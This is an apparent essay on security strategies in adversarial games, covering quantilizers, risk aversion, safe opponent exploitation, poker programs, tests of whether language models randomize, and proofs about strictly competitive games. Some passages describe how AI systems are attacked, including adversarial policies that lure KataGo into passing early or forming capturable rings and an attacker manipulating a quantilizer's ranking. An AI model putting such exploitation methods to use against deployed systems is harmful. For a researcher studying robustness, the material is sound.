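According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), for example, relying on a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most 10 times as harmful as relying on the baseline. A post on the forum LessWrong, *when to use quantilization*, says Taylor also proved that quantilizers have the highest expected payoff of any strategy that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does. The post adds that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, the limit on harm disappears and only copying the baseline has a guarantee.

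The inequality also holds if c is the loss from one particular strike, so a quantilizer's worst-case loss in the two-site game is at most 1/q times the baseline's. When B ranks first, the loss reaches this bound, which is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 at q = 2/3 and 2 × 1.5 = 3 at q = 1/2. An attacker that can influence the ranking could exploit this by feigning interest in B until the defender ranks it first, then striking A. At q = 2/3, this triples the loss from 0.75 to 2.25. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists a general form of this weakness, in which other agents deliberately manipulate the measure that the quantilizer ranks by. MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, which matters here because most conflicts last more than one round.

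### Aversion to risky outcomes

If a conflict can end only in a win or a loss, a player's attitude to risk makes no difference. Let player 1 value winning at a and losing at b, with a > b. Its expected payoff is

a × Pr(win) + b × (1 − Pr(win)) = b + (a − b) × Pr(win),

which rises with the probability of winning. A timid player and a reckless one therefore both maximize that probability, and the opponent minimizes it. Both sides' payoffs can be rescaled so that the game is zero-sum, and the security strategy is the same whatever a and b are.

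A conflict with many possible payoffs can still have only two outcomes that matter to the players. *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers* (Fiat and Papadimitriou, 2010) describes a player who needs money for a life-saving medical procedure and cares only about the chance of winning enough to pay for it. Such a player can count every payoff below the price as 0 and the rest as 1. If the opponent cares only about keeping the player's winnings below the price, the conflict has two outcomes and risk attitudes don't affect either side's choices.

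With graded losses, the two sides' interests are no longer fully opposed. Suppose the defender counts each loss as its square, so that losing B still counts as 1 but losing A counts as 9. The attacker still gains 1 from B and 3 from A. The two sides still rank the three outcomes in opposite order, but both now prefer a certain loss of B to a 20% chance of losing A, because the defender expects −1 rather than −1.8 and the attacker expects 1 rather than 0.6.

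The defender's security mix gives it the same expected payoff whichever site is attacked. Setting 9(1 − p) = p gives p = 0.9 and a guarantee of −0.9. The defender's equilibrium mix must instead leave the attacker indifferent. The attacker's gains haven't changed, so 3(1 − p) = p and p = 0.75 as before. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes A one night in ten, which makes the defender's expected payoff −0.9 whichever site it guards, and so the same for the security mix and the equilibrium mix.

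| Chance of guarding A | Defender's payoff if attacker strikes A | Defender's payoff if attacker strikes B | Attacker's best strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | B |
| 0.76 | −2.16 | −0.76 | B |
| 0.75 | −2.25 | −0.75 | A or B equally |

A defender that can announce its odds does better than −0.9 by committing to guard A with a probability just over 0.75. The attacker then prefers to strike B, and the defender's payoff is about −0.75. At exactly 0.75, the attacker is indifferent between the targets and might strike A. The defender's security mix yields about 0.15 less than this commitment, whereas in the zero-sum version announcing gained nothing.

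The extra caution can also increase losses in the original units. With A counted as 3 and B as 1, this defender loses 0.9 a night against an attacker that always strikes B, instead of 0.75. The defender is right to accept that larger loss if the owner minds losing A nine times as much as losing B. Otherwise, training has given the defender the wrong payoffs.

With a risk-averse defender, the game would be zero-sum only if the attacker's taste for risk exactly mirrored the defender's aversion. If the attacker valued A at 9, the game would be zero-sum again, and guarding A with probability 0.9 would again be optimal. There is no general reason to expect such a match.

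### Players that do not maximize an expectation

So far, the defender's payoffs have included its dislike of risk, and the defender has still maximized its expected payoff. Some risk-averse rules, such as a common one in finance that scores a gamble by its expected payoff minus its variance, can't be written as an expected value under any choice of payoffs.

Fiat and Papadimitriou show that a finite game with such players may have no equilibrium, so Nash's theorem that every finite game has one no longer holds. They start from an example by the economist Vincent Crawford, which becomes the two-site game seen from the attacker's side when one number is set to 3. Suppose the defender uses expectation minus variance and the attacker strikes A with a probability of about 0.089. Guarding either site then scores −0.99 for the defender, but tossing a coin between them scores −1.10, because the coin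 adds variance. The defender never wants to randomize, and if neither side randomizes, one of them always wants to switch sites, as before, so the game has no equilibrium.

The general result needs a score that is strictly convex in the probabilities, meaning that a mix always scores less than the average of its parts. Some single action then beats any mix, so a player with such a score plays a single action in every equilibrium. The only exceptions are games where some mix by the opponents gives two of the player's actions identical distributions of payoffs. Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that these exceptions have probability zero when payoffs are drawn at random. About 63% of large random games have an equilibrium in pure strategies, so about 37% have no equilibrium at all when the players are risk-averse in this sense. Deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium for such players is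 NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

The best worst case for a defender of this type is −1, which it gets by guarding A every night, so its dislike of variance cancels the whole benefit of randomizing.

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, avoid the problem by making players averse only to the randomness of others. One of their measures first averages over the player's own draw and then applies the aversion to what remains:

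f₁(x, y) = (1/τ) ln Σ y(b) e^(−τu₁(x, b)), summed over the opponent's actions b.

The player tries to minimize f₁, and a larger τ means more risk aversion. This is equivalent to imagining an adversary that can distort the opponent's mix but is penalized for moving far from it. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists among such players. They also show that a zero-sum game can stop being strictly competitive when its players are risk-averse in this way. In a simple two-by-two game, for example, one player can lower the risk measure for both by changing its mix.

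Even so, in a zero-sum game, a player with this form of aversion has the same security strategy as a player without it. This is because f₁ is never larger than the player's expected loss against the opponent's most damaging action, and it equals that loss if the opponent takes that action for certain. The optimal pair also remains an equilibrium. Against y\*, the mix x\* has an expected payoff of exactly v whichever of y\*'s actions the opponent draws, so the opponent's draw creates no risk, and no other mix has a higher expected payoff. But f₁ leaves out the risk from the defender's own draw. A defender who guards A three nights in four still sometimes loses 3, and someone who wants an AI system to avoid rare disasters probably wants the measure to include that risk.

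An equilibrium can exist and still be hard to find, so Mazumdar and colleagues add bounded rationality, which means players are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. If the players are risk-averse and error-prone enough, low-regret learning finds an equilibrium whatever the payoffs are. The more risk-averse they are, the less error-prone they need to be. With suitable settings, the model reproduces people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) builds on this approach, using bounded rationality to make the equilibrium unique.

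### Assuming the worst about chance

A security strategy assumes the worst only about the opponent and takes chance events at their actual probabilities. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (Rass, 2015) makes the same distinction for protecting critical infrastructure. The defender knows nothing about the attacker's motives and prepares for any attack on a given list, but the damage from each combination of defence and attack has a known probability distribution.

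Suppose that in the two-site game the guard fails to stop a strike 10% of the time. The expected payoffs become:

| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | −0.3 | −1 |
| Defender guards B | −3 | −0.1 |

The security strategy guards A with a probability of about 0.81 and guarantees an expected payoff of −0.825. A defender that also assumes the worst about chance expects the guard always to fail. Its payoff is then −3 if A is attacked and −1 if B is attacked, whichever site it guards, so it has no reason to prefer one site to the other or to post a guard at all.

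Heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em shows how much this mistake can lose. One player must put in half a big blind before each hand and the other a full big blind, and they swap roles every hand. A player convinced that the cards will always favour the opponent expects to lose any further chips, and so folds at once. That player loses 0.5 and 1 big blinds in turn, or 0.75 a hand on average, which is the figure *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives for always folding. Folding limits the loss on any single hand to one big blind, but a security strategy would break even or better on average, because the game is zero-sum and the players swap roles, which makes its value 0.

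Folding is still far safer than some bolder strategies. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) works out what happens to a player who calls every bet when each side has 200 big blinds. The opponent waits until all the cards are out and bets everything on the better half of its hands. It wins three quarters of those bets and loses a quarter, so the caller loses

½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds a hand.

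Strong programs had a similar weakness on a smaller scale. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports tests of leading programs that played from a simplified version of the game. A fairly simple technique for finding damaging replies won more than 0.75 big blinds a hand from each of them.

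## Checking the opponent and the quality of the solution

Many opponents make mistakes, and a player may have only a rough approximation of its security strategy. A cautious player can lose payoff in either case, even when the two sides' interests are fully opposed.

### What caution gives up against a weak opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The security strategy plays each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it wins, loses and ties equally often, so it earns 0. A player who always answers with paper earns 1. In general,

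forgone gain = [max over x of u₁(x, y)] − u₁(x\*, y),

where x\* is the security strategy and y is what the opponent actually plays. Since x\* earns at least v against any y, the forgone gain can't exceed the amount by which the opponent's own strategy falls short of optimal play.

The gain from exploiting an opponent shrinks quickly as the opponent improves. If the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, paper earns an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round. The player also has to notice the pattern first, and a 40% share of rock is two standard errors above one third only after about 200 rounds.

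A player who suspects a weakness can work out how sure it needs to be before betting on it. Suppose the defender in the two-site game suspects that the attacker always strikes A. Guarding A every night saves 0.75 a night if the suspicion is right, but it costs an extra 0.25 if the attacker is really a maximizer, which would notice and switch to B. If c is the probability that the suspicion is right, the bet pays on average when

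0.75c > 0.25(1 − c), that is, when c > 1/4.

In rock-paper-scissors, switching to paper gains 1 if the opponent always plays rock and loses 1 if the opponent anticipates the switch, so c must be above 1/2 for the switch to be worthwhile. The two-site defender needs less confidence because its bolder strategy also protects the more valuable site.

### Ellsberg's objection

The economist Daniel Ellsberg objected to the maximin rule in a 1956 article, *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist*. A player who follows the rule acts as if the opponent will find the reply that hurts the player most, though the player may have no reason to be so pessimistic. In their memorial essay *Between Worlds*, Moscati and Zappia (2024) describe Ellsberg as critical of game theory and almost obsessed with how it handled uncertainty.

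The American Mathematical Society (AMS) illustrates Ellsberg's complaint with a small game. Two players each call heads or tails. If both call heads, the second pays the first a dollar. If both call tails, the first pays the second a dollar. Otherwise nobody pays. The first player should call heads and the second tails, so nobody is paid. Ellsberg found this reasoning unexciting, and the AMS replies that its logic is hard to fault. But this game is an easy case for the rule, because heads earns the first player exactly one dollar more than tails whatever the second player calls, so the first player doesn't need to be pessimistic to choose it.

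The objection is harder to answer in the two-site game, where the better site to guard depends on the attacker. No estimate of the attacker's odds makes the security mix the only best choice. If the defender believes that the attacker strikes A one night in four, every way of guarding earns −0.75. Under any other estimate, always guarding one particular site is better than the mix.

The reply to this objection is that the mixed strategy protects the defender when its estimate is wrong, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make it wrong. The defender only has to believe the attacker is competent to expect the most damaging response, because that response also gives the attacker the highest payoff. I don't think this fully answers the objection, because a player may have good evidence that its opponent is not competent.

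The same trade-off arises in research on game-playing programs. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, points out that equilibrium play does not use what a player has observed of its opponent. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* calls such play overly conservative against opponents of limited rationality, but adds that a best response to an estimated opponent model is vulnerable to estimation errors and has no safety guarantee.

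### Gambling only what the opponent has given away

According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, two computer scientists known for work on poker, initially conjectured that no method could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. In 2015 they published methods that avoid this risk in some games. These methods let a player risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's errors.

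A gift is an error by the opponent that earns the player more than v when the player uses a security strategy. Neither rock-paper-scissors nor the two-site game has any gifts, because the security strategy earns the same whatever the opponent does. Any attempt to exploit the opponent in these games therefore risks earning less than v.

Now suppose the attacker can also rob a storeroom, which costs the defender 0.25 wherever the guard stands. The security mix still guards A three nights in four and the value is still −0.75, but each robbery of the storeroom is a gift of 0.5. The defender keeps a tally k of its gifts, starting at 0. In round t it chooses its best reply xₜ to its model of the attacker, restricted to mixes that satisfy

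min over y of u₁(xₜ, y) ≥ v − kₜ.

After seeing the attacker's move bₜ, it updates the tally:

kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + u₁(xₜ, bₜ) − v.

If the attacker robs the storeroom on the first night, the tally rises to 0.5. The defender can then guard A for certain, because the worst case of −1 is only 0.25 below the value. If the attacker strikes B on the next two nights, the tally falls to 0.25 and then to 0, and the defender returns to its security mix. The defender's payoffs over the three nights are −0.25, −1 and −1, which add up to three times the value of −0.75. If the attacker had struck A on the second night instead, the tally would have risen to 1.25.

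The guarantee holds in general. The restriction on xₜ means that the tally never goes below 0. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

Σₜ u₁(xₜ, bₜ) = Tv + k_(T+1) ≥ Tv,

so the player's total expected payoff is at least what the security strategy guarantees.

The tally has to leave out luck, so it uses the expected payoff of the mix, not the payoff of the action drawn. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player plays uniformly, but after winning the first round treats the win as a budget and always plays paper in the second. An opponent who knows this habit answers with scissors. The first round is worth 0 on average, but the player wins it a third of the time and then loses 1 in the second, so its expected total is −1/3.

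Other methods set at the start how much the player may risk. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) lets a program use any strategy whose worst case is within a fixed budget ρ of what its starting strategy guarantees. With ρ = 0.25, the two-site defender could guard A with any probability from 2/3 to 1. It would gain up to 0.75 a night from an attacker who always strikes A, but only about 0.08 from one who always strikes B. Unlike with the tally of gifts, the player can fall ρ short of the starting strategy's guarantee in every round.

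Either method requires the player to know the worst case of each strategy it considers. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calculates this worst case exactly by finding the best reply to each candidate strategy in the full game, but it works with games small enough to solve.

### How closely people play minimax

A cautious player gives up more potential winnings against a beginner than against an expert, so it helps to know how well real opponents randomize. Professional tennis is a good test. The server chooses left or right while the receiver decides which side to favour, and one of them wins the point. If the receiver mixes optimally, serves to the left and to the right win equally often. If serves to one side win more often, the server could win more points by serving to that side more.

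In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders studied about 3,000 serves from 10 men's championship matches and found win rates consistent with the theory. With so few serves, the test might have missed moderate errors. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the study with nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches and a more sensitive test. Their test has a random element, so they ran it many times and reported how often it rejected equal win rates at the 5% level.

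The test never rejected the theory for men's first serves, and almost never for their second serves. For women, it rejected the theory in about 45% of runs on first serves and 16% on second serves. The difference came from the lower-ranked receivers. When the receiver ranked above the median, the test was not close to rejecting the theory for women. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men have more to lose from poor receiving because the serve is more effective in the men's game. Men win 64% of points on their serve, compared with 58% for women.

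Optimal play also requires that the last serve not help predict the next. Both men and women fall short of this, though higher-ranked men do better than lower-ranked men. Some of this predictability may be harmless. For example, if a receiver returns a repeated serve more easily, a good server should switch more often than chance would produce.

The evidence from football is thinner, because few players take many penalties and they rarely face the same goalkeeper twice. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) examined all 459 penalties taken in the top French and Italian leagues over three years. The broad pattern matched the theory, but five of the 27 kickers with at least five penalties had success rates that differed between directions at the 10% level, where chance would produce 2.7. Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers in a set of 1,417 penalties, and could reject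 equal scoring rates at the 5% level for only two kickers. Gauriot and colleagues note that his analysis treats different goalkeepers as the same opponent.

Students in laboratories do much worse. When Gauriot and colleagues applied their test to 5,250 decisions from Barry O'Neill's 1987 card-game experiment, every run rejected the theory. Researchers dispute whether professionals carry their skill into the laboratory. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2008 that footballers play abstract games close to equilibrium, but Levitt, List and Reiley could not reproduce the result, and Wooders argued that the original data contradict it. People seem to approach minimax play in a game they have practised for years with a lot at stake. A cautious player would therefore give up little against them in that game, but possibly much more in an unfamiliar one.

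### Language models rarely randomize unaided

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tests whether language models, which produce text by random sampling, also randomize well in games. Six models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models) played matching pennies, in which one player (Row) wins if the two choices match and the other (Column) wins if they differ. In the simplest version, the winner gets two base prizes and the loser gets one. The total is always three, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and each side should play each action half the time.

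Each model appeared to do so on average, but only because Foster varied the order of the actions in the prompt. As Row with reasoning on, the models chose whichever action came first in at least 348 of 360 replies, and Gemma 4 chose it in all 1,440 of its own. An opponent that knew the prompt could win nearly every round and earn almost two base prizes instead of the 1.5 it can guarantee.

In other versions, Foster raised Row's prize for one of the two matches, "Top", to four or eight base prizes, so the game was no longer zero-sum. In equilibrium, Row still plays Top half the time, but at eight base prizes Row's security strategy is to play Top only one time in eight, which guarantees 1.875 base prizes. The models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, and 96% of the people in Goeree and Holt's original experiment chose it too. If Row plays Top this often, it earns at most about 1.05 base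 prizes against an opponent who anticipates it.

In all 48 replies that Foster sampled from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku playing as Column, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one, the model noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium and went on, "But since I have to pick one". The models also failed when Foster dropped the game and told them what odds to use. With reasoning on and unequal odds, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier action every time. When the models were shown their earlier choices and told to mix equally, five of the six switched too often, changing actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, which made their choices even easier to predict than a tennis player's serves.

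When the models had a random number generator and Foster told them what odds to use, their average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. When they had to choose the odds themselves, some stopped using the generator as their own prize rose. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of its decisions in the constant-sum version but in only 7% in the other versions. Averaged over all versions, an opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the models, but had no measurable gain against Haiku and Luna. Foster advises anyone who knows the right odds to tell the model to use them and to supply a generator.

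Earlier papers report similar results. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models struggle to follow stated probabilities. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models played rock-paper-scissors against a program that knew the probability of each of their moves. Models trained further to be helpful and safe did worse than their base models, which the paper attributes to more deterministic play. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that stronger models randomize more when the prompt explains that uniform play is the equilibrium, but that they stop when they face weak opponents and try to exploit them instead. To help models randomize, *String Seed of Thought* (2025) prompts them to write a random string and derive their choice from it. This helped a model hold its own against a strong opponent in 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors.

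A player that uses its security strategy against a language model without a random number generator may get a much lower payoff than it could have. A cautious AI system built on such a model may wrongly treat its own strategy as a security strategy.

### Measuring exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is how far its worst-case payoff falls short of the value of the game:

e(x) = v − min over y of u₁(x, y).

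It is 0 for a security strategy and positive for any other. In the two-site game, a defender who gets the mix slightly wrong has these results:

| Chance of guarding A | Most damaging strike | Worst-case payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | A | −1.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | A | −0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | A or B equally | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | B | −0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | B | −0.85 | 0.10 |

Guarding A too little adds three times as much to the defender's loss as guarding it too much by the same margin. A defender who is unsure of the exact mix should therefore lean towards guarding A too much.

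A wrong payoff table has the same effect as a wrong calculation. If the loss from a successful attack on A is really 4, a defender using the security mix guards A with probability 0.8 and guarantees an expected payoff of at least −0.8. A defender who still believes the loss is 3 guards A with probability 0.75 and loses an average of 1 a night against an attacker who always strikes A, so the exploitability of this mix is 0.2.

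In a small game, we can calculate the exploitability of a strategy x by checking each of the opponent's actions. A large game has too many replies to check, but any damaging reply we find gives a lower bound. If an attacker holds x to a payoff of r, then e(x) is at least v − r. A failed attack does not give an upper bound, because a better attack may exist.

### Poker programs

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. In the mid-2010s, the best programs solved a much smaller version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then translated the solution back to the full game. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how exploitable the resulting strategies were.

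Local best response plays against a program whose strategy it can query. It starts by treating every set of cards the program could hold as equally likely, then updates these probabilities after each of the program's actions. To choose an action, it looks one step ahead and assumes that both sides will only check or call for the rest of the hand. This is a crude way to play, so the program's worst-case loss may be larger than the loss this method finds.

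| Program | Most that local best response won, in big blinds a hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5.1 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4.8 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4.0 |
| Act1 2016 | 3.3 |

Even Act1 lost more than four times what a player who always folds would lose. The three best programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 0.024 big blinds a hand of each other in their matches. Slumbot beat Act1 in that competition but was more exploitable. A good record against other programs is therefore weak evidence that a player has found a security strategy, especially if the other programs make similar simplifications.

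Researchers then began recalculating the strategy during play. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, start from an approximate solution of the whole game and improve it by solving the part that play has reached. A program can't solve that part in isolation, because the best way to play it depends on what the program would have done in parts play never reached. Their safe methods limit how much more exploitable the recalculated strategy can be than the original. In the same period Libratus, a program by Brown and Sandholm, beat top professionals at the no-limit game, but those matches did not measure its worst case.

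The weakness of the starting strategy also matters for safe exploitation. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that in large games, even a strategy that does not try to exploit anyone may be exploitable. Requiring an exploiting strategy never to fall short of the game's true value would then hold it to a higher standard than the ordinary strategy meets.

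### The attacks on KataGo

Go has no hidden information, so an optimal player doesn't need to randomize. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. These programs played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its neural network while planning, but they had no access to the network's weights.

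One attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and captured the whole ring. The new attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of KataGo's training compute.

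The attacking programs played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the sides swap colours so that the value of the game is 0, a program that loses 97% of its games to some opponent has an exploitability of at least 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, which prepared it for opponents that play as it does. It never had a security strategy, so its defeats are not evidence against such strategies.

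Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added positions from the ring attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues themselves trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Each defence coped well with attacks it had trained on or did not stop new ones:

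| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
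| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. But an attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute still won 81% of games against the program that had been through nine rounds, when that program searched only 512 positions per move.

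Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, but that defending against attackers who adapt is hard. They suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or using methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium. One such method, DeepNash, has scaled to the board game Stratego, whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's.

### Moves outside the model

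KataGo's model of Go included every legal move, but its solution was poor. A good solution can also fail because the model leaves out some of the opponent's moves. Lisý and Bowling tested a poker program that kept full information about the cards but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot and bet everything. It lost at most 0.09 big blinds a hand to an opponent limited to the same actions, but 2.4 to local best response choosing from 56 bet sizes. The program mapped each bet size outside its model to one in the model, and softening that mapping only reduced the loss to about 2 big blinds a hand.

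The same thing can happen in the two-site game. Suppose there is a third site, C, worth 2, which the defender wrongly believes the attacker can't reach. A defender using the security mix for A and B never guards C, so an attacker who strikes it takes 2 every night, although the defender calculated an expected loss of at most 0.75 a night. A defender who had included C would guard A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, and would lose at most 1.2 a night on average.

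## Testing whether the two sides' interests are fully opposed

Even with an accurate security strategy and a competent opponent, a player still has to check the payoffs. A player loses nothing by being cautious against an opponent who maximizes its own payoff if their interests are fully opposed, meaning that the two sides rank all outcomes, and all lotteries over them, in opposite order. A conflict can appear to meet this condition but fail it because of a small loss that benefits neither side or an outcome that both sides dislike. Checking takes only a little arithmetic, and if the conflict narrowly fails, a similar calculation gives an upper bound on how much the player can lose by being cautious.

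### Payoffs, not resources

A contest over a fixed stock of something, such as territory or computing power, need not be zero-sum, although people often call it that. The territory one side gains may be worth more or less to it than it was to the side that lost it. Suppose two sides contest 100 square kilometres, and each values its share at the square root of the area because the first few kilometres matter most. Their payoffs then add up to about 14 if they split the land evenly, but only 10 if one side takes all of it.

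| Outcome | Side 1's payoff | Side 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 takes everything | 10 | 0 |
| Even split | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Side 2 takes everything | 0 | 10 |

A coin toss for the whole territory is worth 5 to each side, so both prefer the even split. They share an interest in avoiding the gamble, even though the total amount of land is fixed.

The researcher Abram Demski argues in *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* that we can't tell how the two sides' payoffs compare just from knowing that theft only transfers property or that an election only transfers power. A comment on the post suggests saying "zero-sum in political power", which leaves open the possibility that some election results are better for everyone than others. Demski thinks the most common error is applying worst-case reasoning to a situation because someone has described it as zero-sum.

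The list of outcomes also has to be complete. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes a game in which only one player has a choice. That player can do nothing, which leaves both with nothing, or make a sacrifice that costs it 1 dollar and earns the other player 3. The players' interests are fully opposed over these two outcomes. But if the second player can pay the first 2 dollars for the sacrifice, each ends up 1 dollar better off than if the first had done nothing. Leaving this payment off the list would make their interests look fully opposed when they aren't. The list also needs to include other possible deals, losses from fighting, and outcomes that ruin both sides.

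### Checking for a falling line

Mark each outcome as a point, with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis. Interests are fully opposed if all the points lie on one falling straight line:

u₂ = μ − λu₁, with λ > 0.

Two outcomes o and o′ that give player 1 different payoffs determine the line:

λ = [u₂(o) − u₂(o′)] / [u₁(o′) − u₁(o)] and μ = u₂(o) + λu₁(o).

If λ is positive, the remaining step is to check that every other outcome satisfies the equation. If the points lie on a rising line, the players want the same thing. If the line is horizontal or vertical, one of them doesn't care about the outcome.

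Adding up the payoffs in each cell is an unreliable test. Demski shows this with matching pennies, where Alice wins if the choices match and Bob wins if they differ. If Alice gets 100 for a win, Bob gets 1 for a win, and either gets 0 for a loss, the payoffs add up to 100 in some cells and 1 in others, so the game looks far from zero-sum. But the scale of each player's payoffs is arbitrary, and dividing Alice's by 100 gives a constant sum of 1. The line test needs no rescaling, because both outcomes lie on the line u₂ = 1 − u₁/100.

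Win-or-lose conflicts always pass the test, because they have only two points, and two points always lie on a line. A game with a third possible result can fail. Suppose two chess players both count a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as 0.4. The draw lies below the line between the other two points, and both players would rather decide the game by a coin toss, worth 0.5 to each, than draw. If one valued a draw at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, the game would pass.

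The defender who squares each loss fails the test in the same way. The three outcomes are the points (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−9, 3). On the line through the first two points, the attacker would gain 9 from site A, but the attacker gains only 3.

### Why the line has to be straight

When outcomes lie on a falling curve, it is also true that none is better for both players than another. But a straight line between two points on the curve runs above or below the curve, so a lottery between those two outcomes is better for both players, or worse for both, than some outcome between them.

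This argument is incomplete, because players who randomize independently can't produce every lottery. If each tosses its own coin in a two-by-two game, all four cells are possible. To land only in the top left and bottom right cells, they would need to share a coin. The full claim is that the points must lie on a line even if joint gains are ruled out only for independent mixed strategies. Luce and Raiffa relied on this claim in 1957 and Robert Aumann stated it in 1987, but neither proved it. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved it in 2009 in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*.

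A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever both players change their mixed strategies, one player's expected payoff rises and the other's falls, or both stay the same. It is a theorem that in every such game with finitely many actions, the players' payoffs u₁ and u₂ satisfy u₂ = μ − λu₁ for some constants μ and λ > 0. Replacing u₁ with λu₁ − μ, which represents the same preferences, makes the game zero-sum.

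One of their two proofs starts by rescaling player 1's payoffs to run from 0 in its worst cell to 1 in its best, which gives A′. Rescaling player 2's losses, −u₂, in the same way gives B′. (If one player gets the same payoff in every cell, so does the other, and there is nothing to prove.) Player 1's best cell must be a worst cell for player 2. Otherwise, moving to player 2's worst cell would hurt player 2 without helping player 1, which strict competition rules out. So A′ and B′ are both 1 in that cell, and by the same reasoning both are 0 in player 1's worst cell.

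Suppose the two tables differ somewhere, and let c be the cell where the gap between them is largest. Let the players shift probability gradually from the cell worth 0 to the cell worth 1. The expected value of A′ moves continuously from 0 to 1, so at some point it equals the value of A′ in c, and player 1 is indifferent between the mix and c. Under strict competition, player 2 must be indifferent too, so the expected value of B′ equals its value in c. The average gap under the mix therefore equals the largest gap in the table. But the mix gives some weight to a cell with no gap, so its average gap must be smaller than the largest one, which is a contradiction. The tables must therefore be identical, and undoing the rescaling gives the falling line.

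Conversely, if the payoffs in all the cells lie on a downward-sloping line, so do all averages of them, so checking the pure outcomes is enough. Players can rank those outcomes in opposite order without having fully opposed interests, as the example of squared losses shows.

Raimondo extended the theorem in 2023 to games where each player picks a number from an interval and the payoffs are continuous. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) covers a wider class of games that includes those in both earlier results. It assumes only that each player can mix any two of its strategies and that the expected payoff of a mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs from the two. One proof uses the fact that any three pairs of strategies generate a game with at most three actions a side. The 2009 theorem applies to that game, so the three corresponding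 points lie on a downward-sloping line. Two points with different payoffs fix the line, and using any other pair of strategies as the third shows that its point lies on the same line.

### Shared and opposed parts

Few conflicts pass exactly, so it helps to know how far one departs from full opposition. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any two-player game into a part where the players have identical payoffs and a zero-sum part. If A is the table of player 1's payoffs and B the table of player 2's, then

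A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2,

B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2.

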